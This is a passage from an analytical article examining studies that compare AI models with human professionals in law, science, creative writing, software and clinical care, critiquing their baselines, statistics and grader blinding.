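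Individual professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best professor was about level with the models. The share of each professor's answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

Salinas and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by telling the models to aim for about 90 words, based on sample answers from the professors. Longer answers still tended to win, so the researchers predicted the models' win rates from length, structure, tone and other surface features. The models won more often than predicted, which suggests that the professors also preferred the content.

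However, the researchers asked the professors to write for no more than three minutes and not to look anything up. This is a fair imitation of office hours, but it is weak evidence of how a model would compare with a lawyer who spends a day on a memo.

Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. When two professors judged the same pair involving Gemini, they agreed about 65% to 77% of the time, depending on the type of question, which the researchers note is higher than the minimum agreement the win rates would allow. But two professors who each independently chose Gemini 76% of the time would agree on 63% of pairs by chance. The professors agreed clearly more often than that on policy questions (77%), but barely more often on doctrine and invented facts (65%).

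The professors did their grading in August 2025. The researchers later had an automated judge compare newer models' answers with the professors'. It ranked every AI system above the professors on average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first.

### Lawyers doing legal research

Practising lawyers had more time in *VLAIR*, the testing company Vals AI's October 2025 report on legal research. Large law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, along with reference answers. Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any tool except generative AI. The AI products were ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

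At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They compared each answer with the law firm's model answer rather than with the other answers. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and form for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal AI products (80%), but the legal products scored six points higher on average for their sources.

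The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI says they had an advantage on questions that needed context, judgement or a comparison of several jurisdictions. The scoring may also have underrated them. Their answers were shorter, which a client might prefer, but often lost marks for leaving out something in the reference answer, even when what they wrote was correct.

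Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The AI products' average beat the lawyers' score on 75% of the questions. The report gives the average margin as 31 points where the AI was ahead and 9 where the lawyers were. Those numbers would put the AI about 21 points ahead overall, but its actual lead was between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently from the totals.

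The choice of products and questions also limits the result. Companies volunteered their products and could withdraw them before publication. Several that had signed up for an earlier version of the legal research test chose not to take part in this one. Most of the questions seem to have been direct and to have had a single answer, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*. In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers beat the AI tools at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Those results are old, but the newer report didn't repeat either task.

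### Questions about the scientific literature

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to answer scientists' questions about what is known on a topic, drawing on many papers and citing them correctly. It searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer from the passages it finds, generates feedback on the draft and revises it.

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen experts compared these with the systems' answers. Twelve of the 16 had also written answers, but the researchers did not assign them questions they had answered themselves.

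| System | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with a small open model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

Searching the literature more than doubled GPT-4o's win rate. The same model did badly in GDPval, so a generally weak model can beat experts at one kind of task if it has the right tools. Chatbots now normally include search, and ChatGPT used it by default when Vals AI tested it in July 2025, so a current chatbot is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one.

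The answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the experts'. To test whether length explained the system's success, Asai and colleagues cut 50 of its answers to roughly the length of a human answer and had experts grade them again. The shortened answers won or tied 75% of the time, against 76.8% for the full-length answers, so length explains little of the result.

Graders spent only about five minutes on each comparison, which isn't long enough to look up many citations. Asai and colleagues read 59 of the graders' explanations and found that 29% mentioned how much the answer covered, while only 9% mentioned citations. In a separate check of GPT-4o without search, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist. GPT-4o still won or tied 46% of its comparisons with experts, though it may have invented references at a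 similar rate in those answers.

The researchers don't mention blinding when they describe the experts' grading. Even with the labels removed, an answer more than twice as long as the other would have been easy to recognise.

### Research ideas, before and after someone tried them

A research idea is only useful if it works, whereas a literature answer is useful once someone has checked it. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University compared research ideas from AI and from people in two linked studies. In the first, an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, proposed ideas for new projects. Expert reviewers, scoring the ideas blind, rated the AI's as more novel than the researchers' and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

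In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those scores predicted how well the ideas would work in practice. They had 43 other researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI's. These researchers picked topics they knew and then received an idea at random, without being told who had written it. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, also blind, scored the results.

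| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human idea on paper | Human idea carried out | AI idea on paper | AI idea carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's scores fell significantly further than the humans' on all four measures. The AI ended up behind on all of them, but those final gaps are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Most become significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, which they are not, because each project received four or five. The AI's lead therefore disappeared, but it is still uncertain whether the human ideas were better.

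Si and colleagues checked whether something other than the quality of the AI's ideas could explain the result. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so the people who carried out the AI's ideas don't appear to have done a worse job. The researchers allowed changes only to experimental details, but for six of the AI's ideas these included replacing a planned evaluation by human participants with an automated one to save time and money. One of these ideas had excited a reviewer because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer marked the finished project down for not having them. The AI's scores still fell significantly further when the researchers left out those six projects.

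The main cause seems to be that reviewers of a plan have to guess whether it will work. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. After the experiments, almost every reviewer considered how well the method had performed, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that nobody had mentioned before.

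Reviewers overrated only the AI's ideas. They predicted the effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, at 4.8 both before and after, so general optimism can't fully explain the overrating. The way the AI's ideas were selected may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. That process picks the ideas that look best on paper, some of which will be worse than they look.

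The study covers only a 2024 AI model and one narrow kind of research, new ways of prompting language models. A newer model might propose ideas that hold up better, but the problem with judging plans doesn't depend on the model's age. In most cases, the scores ideas received as plans were only weakly related to their scores after someone had tried them, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers as plans tended to excite them less once tried.

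### Imitating a famous author

In creative writing, the result depended on how researchers prepared the model and on who was judging. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and the models produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. Both groups received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a description of what should happen in the scene. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

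The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and left the passage that the writers were imitating out of the training material.

The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated members of the public, compared the passages in pairs. The writers never judged their own work. Readers had to choose which passage was better written and, with the real author's passage in front of them, which was closer to it in style.

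Chakrabarty and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI with probability p, those odds are p / (1 − p) and (1 − p) / p, so:

odds ratio = [ p / (1 − p) ]²

The published ratio of 8.16 for trained writers judging the fine-tuned model's style corresponds to a win rate of 74%, not the nearly 90% it may suggest. The table gives all results as win rates. Those for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' own estimates, and the others are calculated from the formula.

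| Model | Question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

With ordinary prompting, trained writers clearly preferred human work, while the public slightly preferred the AI's. A study using only one of these groups would have missed the disagreement. Trained writers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did, so they seem to have been responding to specific features of the writing, and clichés were one of them. An automated detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés helped to identify the prompted passages, but they explained almost none of readers' choices when the AI was fine-tuned.

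After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. The trained writers' preference for its writing was modest, with a 95% range of about 52% to 63%, and that estimate is based on only 30 AI passages, one for each author. The style comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the model trained on an author's entire output while the writers got 20 excerpts.

These were short imitations of a set scene, which is a very different task from writing a novel. The models are also from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether trained writers would still reject prose from a newer chatbot that has had no special training.

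### Code that passes its tests

Unlike fiction, software can be checked automatically to see whether it does its job. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. But in practice a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project.

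For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers of three projects review 296 SWE-bench-passing patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers judged each patch on its own, either accepting it or asking for changes, so the study has no win rate.

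The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although every patch had already passed a real review. METR treated 68% as the rate that good work reaches when reviewers are inconsistent, and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A 34% acceptance rate would therefore become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

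The adjustment is imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the same model's score between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of Anthropic's models. Similarly, its GDPval deliverables lost mainly because of formatting. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them and being rejected only for poor quality, which is progress that the acceptance rate doesn't show.

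METR warns against reading its results as a contest between models and people. The human patches had usually been through rounds of comments and revision, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. Maintainers may also have recognised patches that were already in their projects. In the models' favour, METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would normally count against a patch.

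METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. It checked 27 problems and found one where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* is more critical of such tests, arguing that they can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. If so, METR's figures leave out some AI patches that a maintainer would have accepted.

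### Where the fields agree and where they part

Models do best at short texts that answer a clear question, and this holds for law and the scientific literature as it does for clinical work. In law and the scientific literature, models won or tied about three quarters of comparisons even when their answers were about as long as the experts'. The experts took between three minutes and an hour to write each answer, so models may not do as well on a legal brief or a review article that takes weeks.

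Giving a model extra tools, sources or training can reverse the result of a comparison, but it doesn't always help. GPT-4o went from losing to winning on literature questions when it was given search, and fine-tuning led the trained writers to prefer the AI's work. Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM, which won only 40% of its comparisons with plain Gemini and did hardly better on questions that the casebook answered.

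The fields differ most in how much a grader can learn by reading. Graders who read research ideas overrated the AI's, and the weaknesses appeared when someone ran the experiments. With code, automated tests passed AI work in which an experienced reader found faults. GDPval's graders judge finished files before anyone has used them, so they could likewise overrate the AI's work when the deliverable is a plan.

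## How good is the human work in the comparison?

A win rate compares a model with particular people working under particular conditions. The doctors in the Reddit study were volunteers typing to strangers, the law professors had three minutes per answer, and the lawyers in Vals AI's test had two weeks. The AI came out ahead each time, but the meaning of "better than professionals" depends on who the professionals were, how long they had, what tools they could use and how much they earned.

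### The author's version

OpenAI confirms that in GDPval the person who wrote the task also produced the human deliverable, which gives the human side an advantage. The task writer has done the job before, and the request is their own description of it. Suppose the concierge knows that new members always ask about late check-out. They may cover it in the PDF without mentioning it in the request, and a grader who has worked at a front desk will appreciate that. A model or another concierge would have to think of it unprompted. The review process may also help the task writer, because some human deliverables have probably been through several drafts with reviewers' comments, while the model got no feedback.

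Each task has only one human version, which may be neither the author's best work nor typical of the profession. Some authors made the deliverable for the project rather than for an employer, so no client would complain if it was mediocre. An author may also have a personal style that colleagues dislike.

Nobody knows which effect is larger, because no second professional did the tasks. The researchers could find out by having one work from the request and the files, then comparing the result with the original professional's work, as they did with the model's. If authors had no advantage, the second professional would win about as often as lose. If the second professional won or tied only 40% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be better than a colleague's score. At GDPval's average of $361 per task, 220 new deliverables would cost about $79,000. Grading them would add about $26,000,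 assuming three graders per deliverable, an hour per comparison and the minimum rate of pay.

### Beating one professional and beating the best of five

Suppose five concierges write the manual, and the model's version is as good as theirs on average. The model's version then beats any one of theirs half the time, but if all six are equally likely to be the best, it beats all five only one time in six.

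A model whose work never varies does even worse. If its manual is always of median quality for concierges, it beats all five of theirs only when all five fall in the lower half. The chance of that is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 3%.

Both calculations also work for stronger models. If a model of constant quality beats a given professional with probability *p*, it beats the best of five with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>. For a model whose quality varies as much as the professionals' does, the Bradley–Terry formula extends to six competitors. If each professional has strength 1 and the model has strength *s*, the model beats a given professional with probability *s* / (*s* + 1) and all five with probability *s* / (*s* + 5).

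| Beats one professional | Beats the best of five, constant quality | Beats the best of five, varying quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 17% |
| 70% | 17% | 32% |
| 85% | 44% | 53% |

If ties count as wins, GPT-5.5 beats a single professional about 85% of the time. A model with that score would therefore beat the best of five professionals only about half the time. The first column is the relevant one for a golf club with one concierge, while the other two are relevant for a firm that has five people draft a pitch and sends the client the best one.

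### Junior doctors in Kenya

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 doctors on 507 short cases written by Kenyan nurses. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is always better.

| Criterion | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
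| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

Of the 51 doctors, 27 had less than a year of experience. The paper's introduction describes them as nurses and clinical officers, but according to the methods section, all of them had medical degrees.

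The doctors answered in a workshop, away from their patients, and wrote by hand for about 10 to 15 minutes per case. The researchers told them to reply as if advising a nurse, and to include a brief summary, likely diagnoses, tests and treatment. The doctors did not see the scoring criteria. They wrote more than 5,000 answers. If they worked alone and shared the cases equally, each wrote about 100 answers, which would take 17 to 26 hours.

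The prompt told each model that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and should draw on local guidelines where appropriate. The doctors' instructions, as the paper describes them, did not mention guidelines, so the first row of the table partly measures something that only the models were told to do. The models also wrote much longer answers, with medians ranging from 377 to 1,015 words, compared with 100 for the doctors.

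Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience rated the answers in pairs, without being told who or what had written them. They discussed large disagreements, and when their scores differed by one point, the lower score counted. Their agreement on the doctors' answers ranged from 0.07 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' task and the models' task were not equivalent. The doctors were giving practical advice to a nurse and could assume she knew her job, whereas the researchers wanted to see the best the models could do.

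Length and instructions could explain much of the gap in completeness. A doctor who tells a nurse to start fluids may see no need to remind her to monitor the patient, but a grader looking for omissions may want the reminder. The gap in accuracy is harder to explain this way, since a short answer can still be correct. The doctors also averaged only 2.99 for understanding the question, while every model scored at least 4.32. The researchers had already removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors, then 15 more that did not fit the question, which should have raised the doctors' scores. These doctors' answers were probably worse than the models', though by less than the ratings suggest.

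The comparison is still relevant to a Kenyan nurse, because the doctors available to advise her are often early in their careers. It does not show that the models would beat experienced Kenyan doctors. The six graders were experienced doctors, but they wrote no answers for the comparison.

### Doctors and nurses in Rwanda

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited more experienced clinicians: 14 general practitioners with two to five years of practice and six senior nurses with at least five. The questions came from 101 community health workers, who recorded them in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language.

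The clinicians used a website to listen to a recording of each question or read it in English or Kinyarwanda. They summarised the question in their own words, then typed or dictated an answer in either language. Most general practitioners preferred English and most nurses preferred Kinyarwanda. GPT-4o translated each answer into the other language, and linguists edited the translations. The 20 clinicians wrote about 270 answers each. The researchers paid general practitioners $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80, and paying per answer rewards speed.

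Six senior doctors rated a sample of the answers on 11 criteria, and the final analysis covered 506 questions. In English, Google's Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, 0.83 points more than the general practitioners, and its lead on individual criteria ranged from 0.38 to 1.10. The clinicians' answers were brief here too. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important.

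Language does not seem to explain the gap. Clinicians received similar scores in English and in Kinyarwanda. The models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda, except for Meditron-70B, a medical model whose answers in that language were unusable.

Whether the graders could tell who wrote each answer may have mattered more. Rutunda and colleagues don't mention hiding this from them. The graders rated all six answers to a question together, five from models and one from a clinician, so a short clinician's answer would have been easy to spot among five long ones.

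In Kenya, even the lowest-scoring model led by more than 1.3 points on five of the 11 criteria, a larger lead than Gemini 2 had on any criterion in Rwanda. This fits the idea that experience and working conditions matter, but the questions, graders and models also differed. The studies aren't fully independent either, since six researchers worked on both and the scoring criteria are very similar.

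A better test would give both sides the same task. Researchers could limit the models to 100 words of advice for a nurse, or give the doctors the professor's instructions and an hour at a keyboard. If the gap then closed, the different conditions would explain most of it.

### What researchers should report

The human performance against which researchers compare a model is called a *human baseline*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, includes a short set of requirements for one:

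- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
- their results, and any differences between the human test and the model's;
- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use.

Researchers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference. The standard covers a specialised field, but the same information matters when the work being compared is a legal memo or a spreadsheet. The table lists the standard's main items for each of the three studies, along with time and pay.

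| | GDPval | Kenya | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | At least five per occupation | 51 | 20 |
| Experience | At least 4 years, 14 on average | Mostly under 1 year | 2–5 years (doctors), at least 5 (nurses) |
| Recruitment | LinkedIn and direct outreach | Doctors of the kind who supervise nurses | Through senior hospital staff |
| Time | About 7 hours per task, self-reported | 10–15 minutes per case | No figure |
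| Pay | At least $40 an hour | About $3.35 per case | $5.43 or $3.80 per answer |
| Resources | No details | Pen and paper, no mention of reference works | Website with dictation, no mention of reference works |

GDPval describes the professionals well, although the researchers collected no demographic information beyond region and work experience. It is less informative about their results, because it uses the human deliverables only as the standard for the models and gives no figure for how professionals do against one another.

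The largest gap in the reporting is about the professionals' working conditions. The 2026 version of *GDPval* discloses that people worked through a graphical interface while some models ran through a programming interface. It gives no details of the software, reference material or help from colleagues that the professionals could use. The researchers say they followed "recommended reporting practices", but the source they cite is a study of which tasks people use Claude for, so it is unclear which practices they mean.

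### Professionals who use AI

Neither version of the GDPval paper gives a rule on whether the professionals could use AI. The researchers compare the cost and speed of models with those of "unaided experts" but don't explain how they ensured that the experts were unaided. Some deliverables may predate ChatGPT, since the professionals could draw on work from their careers. For anything newer, a professional could have asked a chatbot for a first draft. *GDPval* discloses that some images and videos in the dataset feature AI-generated people, but these may be in the reference files instead of the deliverables.

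Undisclosed use of AI by the professionals could raise or lower the model's win rate. A professional who uses AI well produces a stronger deliverable, so the model looks worse than it would against unaided work. If a professional instead submits a lightly edited chatbot draft, the graders are in effect comparing two models, and the chatbot may be older than the model being tested.

The Kenyan doctors wrote their answers by hand, so they would have had to copy out a chatbot's answer to use it. The Rwandan clinicians could have pasted one into the website, and had a reason to because they were paid per answer, but their short answers suggest that they rarely did. Vals AI avoided this by forbidding its lawyers to use generative AI.

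Banning the professionals from using AI makes it clear what the model's work is being compared with, but the result becomes less useful as AI becomes a normal tool. An accountant working without AI may soon be as unusual as one working without a spreadsheet. An employer deciding whether a model can do a job alone needs to know how its work compares with that of a professional who has the same model. That comparison is harder for the model to win, as GLM 5.2's weaker results against AI-assisted work suggest.

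Unaided professionals are still the better baseline for tracking progress. Researchers can reuse the same human work when a new model comes out, so they can compare this year's win rate with last year's. Work by AI-assisted professionals goes out of date as the tools improve, and researchers would have to pay for new work.

A study could compare a model's work with work by a professional working alone and work by a professional using that model. GDPval's graders could rank all three, since they already rank several deliverables at once.

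## Are the graders really blind, and does it change their verdicts?

Graders can often tell which work came from an AI even when the names are removed. Suppose both versions of the golf club's manual have the file name "manual.pdf", but one begins "I've put together a comprehensive guide for your team". Anyone who uses a chatbot at work will suspect that a chatbot wrote that one. This doesn't mean the verdict will change, because a grader who recognizes the chatbot's manual might mark it down, favor it, or judge it as they would have anyway.

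There is good evidence that people who often write with AI can recognise its prose, so comparisons of written work are often less blind than they look. The evidence on how recognising AI prose affects graders' verdicts is much more limited, and it doesn't show a consistent bias for or against AI.

### What gives a model away

*GDPval* lists some clues to who made a deliverable that remained after the researchers removed models' names from the file names. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers concede that experts may have been able to infer who made a deliverable.

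The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs were another giveaway, at least for a grader who had already seen a few. The researchers report that weaker models' work was easier to tell apart from professionals'.

The study's design may also have helped graders identify the professional's work. Some graders judged the same task more than once, and each task has only one human deliverable, so they would have seen it again beside a different AI deliverable. A grader who remembered it could recognize it as the human one without any clue from its style. Graders who ranked several deliverables at once could also look for the one that differed from the rest. The paper doesn't report how often either happened, or any guesses by graders about who made each deliverable.

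### How well people recognise AI text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers labeled non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and target length. The freelancers saw the articles one at a time and didn't know that they came in pairs.

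Four of the freelancers never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. On the first 60 articles they did little better than chance, catching 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeling about 52% of the human ones as AI. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models for writing or editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled only 3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

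Those five then judged four more sets of 60 articles, half of them written by AI. The table shows how many of the AI articles they identified.

| AI articles written by | Average of the five | Lowest of the five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid giveaways | 74% | 0% | 100% |

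The majority vote was wrong about the source of only one of the 300 articles, which included human-written ones. But graders in a blind comparison work alone, so their average individual accuracy is more relevant, and it was lower for the newer model, o1-pro. Most of that drop came from one person, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and so missed nearly all of o1-pro's articles.

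The freelancers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed examples that always came in threes, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One of them noticed the names, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. For the last set, Russell and colleagues collected these clues in a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader using it would mistake for human writing. The model varied its names, but it gave people titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists do.

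These results don't carry over directly to GDPval because the models were from 2024, the work was short articles, and the freelancers knew they were looking for AI. A grader who is thinking about a valuation may never ask who wrote it. But a grader who can compare both versions side by side has an easier job than someone who sees one article at a time. Writing with a chatbot has become much more common too, so an accountant who does it every day may now be closer in skill to the five good detectors than to the four poor ones.

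### Asking graders to guess

Drug trials have the same problem, since a patient may recognise a drug from its side effects. Some researchers therefore ask participants which treatment they think they got, and compare the answers with chance. A common measure is Bang's blinding index, which the statistician Heejung Bang proposed in 2004. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain how to calculate it for each group in a trial:

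index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index is 0 if people are right as often as they are wrong, 1 if everyone is right and −1 if everyone is wrong. By a common rule of thumb, anything between −0.2 and 0.2 counts as good blinding.

*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, a procedure on the lining of the womb, gives a real example. Of 139 women who had the procedure, 89 guessed correctly, 18 thought they had received the placebo, and 32 didn't know. The index is (89 − 18) / 139, or 0.51. In the placebo group, 72 guessed correctly, 40 guessed wrong, and 27 didn't know, for an index of 0.23. Both values are outside the usual range, so many of the women could tell which they had received.

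Researchers need the index for both groups because people in both may be making the same guess. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had the sham version also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. The patients couldn't tell the treatments apart. A grader who suspected that every piece of work was by AI would produce a similar pattern.

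This can't happen when a grader must say which of two deliverables is the model's, because a right guess about one is also a right guess about the other. A single index is then enough. If graders can't answer "don't know", the index equals twice the share of right guesses minus one, so it is 0.5 when 75% of guesses are right.

Several comparisons of AI with professionals have collected guesses. The indices in the table combine both groups.

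| What the experts judged | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart measurements by AI or a sonographer | 32% | 24% | 43% | 0.08 |
| Brain scan readings by AI or a junior radiologist | 27% | 25% | 48% | 0.02 |
| Answers to ear, nose and throat cases | 98% | – | – | About 0.97 |

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), ten cardiologists reviewed estimates of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and were then asked whether the AI or a sonographer had made them. When they ventured a guess, they were right 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. The published indices for the two groups appear to be swapped, since the counts give 0.075 for the AI's estimates and 0.088 for the sonographers'.

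In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed readings of newborns' brain scans. The paper gives an index of 0.007 for the AI and −0.031 for the junior radiologists. The minus sign is probably a mistake, because the senior radiologists guessed right more often than wrong overall.

Neither of these AI systems was a language model, and a measurement leaves much less room for style than a written answer does. The ear, nose and throat consultants in Buhr and colleagues' study could almost always tell which answers came from a chatbot, and so could the evaluators of advice about drug treatment. Length alone would have been enough to identify many of the chatbots' answers.

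Guesses can also mislead. Suppose graders can't recognise a model's style but assume that the better deliverable is the AI's. If the model wins 80% of comparisons, 80% of their guesses will be right, and the index will be 0.6 even though recognition influenced no verdict. If they assume instead that the better one is the professional's, the index will be −0.6. Drug trials have a similar problem, because a patient who gets better may conclude that the pills were real. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* makes this point and cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported testing their blinding.

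Such doubts led CONSORT, the main reporting standard for clinical trials, to drop its request for these tests. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) cites a lack of evidence for the practice and concerns about whether any such test is valid. The case for asking for guesses is stronger in AI comparisons, because a second group of practitioners can guess who made each deliverable without judging its quality. Their guesses would show how recognisable the work is, without the influence of an earlier preference.

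### What recognition could do to a win rate

Suppose 60% of graders recognise the model's work and choose it 35% of the time, while the other 40% don't recognise it and choose it 50% of the time. The win rate is:

0.60 × 35% + 0.40 × 50% = 21% + 20% = 41%

If the graders who recognised the model would otherwise have chosen it half the time, recognition lowered its result by nine points and made it look worse than the professionals when it was equally good. If those graders had instead favoured the model by the same margin, choosing it 65% of the time, its result would have been 59%. Unlike random grader error, recognition can therefore move an even result away from 50%.

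The same 41% could arise without any bias. A PDF full of black squares is easy to recognise as AI work and is also worse, so graders who recognise it have good reason to reject it. Graders who recognise AI work have also probably used AI more than the other graders, and may know where to look for its mistakes. Splitting the verdicts by whether the grader guessed right therefore can't show by itself that recognition changed them.

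Bias of this kind matters most for results near 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on GDPval, and if recognition had lowered that score by nine points, it would otherwise have been about 57%. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is harder to attribute to bias. If its work were only level with that of professionals, between 62% and 70% of graders would have to recognise it to produce that score, even if all who did so chose it every time. The exact share depends on how many of the other verdicts were ties.

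### Does the label itself change a verdict?

The cleanest way to test whether graders' verdicts depend on who they think made the work is to randomise the label. Researchers show the same deliverable to two groups of graders, telling one that a professional made it and the other that a model did. Since the work is identical, any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the label.

The study of advice to faculty physicians in internal medicine comes close to this, and the physicians' beliefs about the source made little difference to their judgments. But the study covered only one specialty and one kind of short text, and physicians who are used to taking colleagues' advice may be unusually willing to judge advice on its content.

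The heart trial also allows a rough check, because He and colleagues recorded how much the cardiologists changed each estimate. The table shows the average change in percentage points. A smaller change means the cardiologist agreed more closely with the estimate.

| The cardiologist thought it came from | AI estimates | Sonographer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| A sonographer | 3.4 | 4.0 |
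| Unsure | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The cardiologists' beliefs about who had made an estimate made little difference to how much they corrected it. They corrected the AI's estimates slightly more when they thought the AI had made them, and the sonographers' estimates slightly less when they thought the AI had made those. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AI's advantage was largest when the cardiologists had no idea who had made the estimate, so favouritism towards AI doesn't explain it. But their beliefs weren't assigned at random, and something about the estimate itself may have influenced both the guess and the correction.

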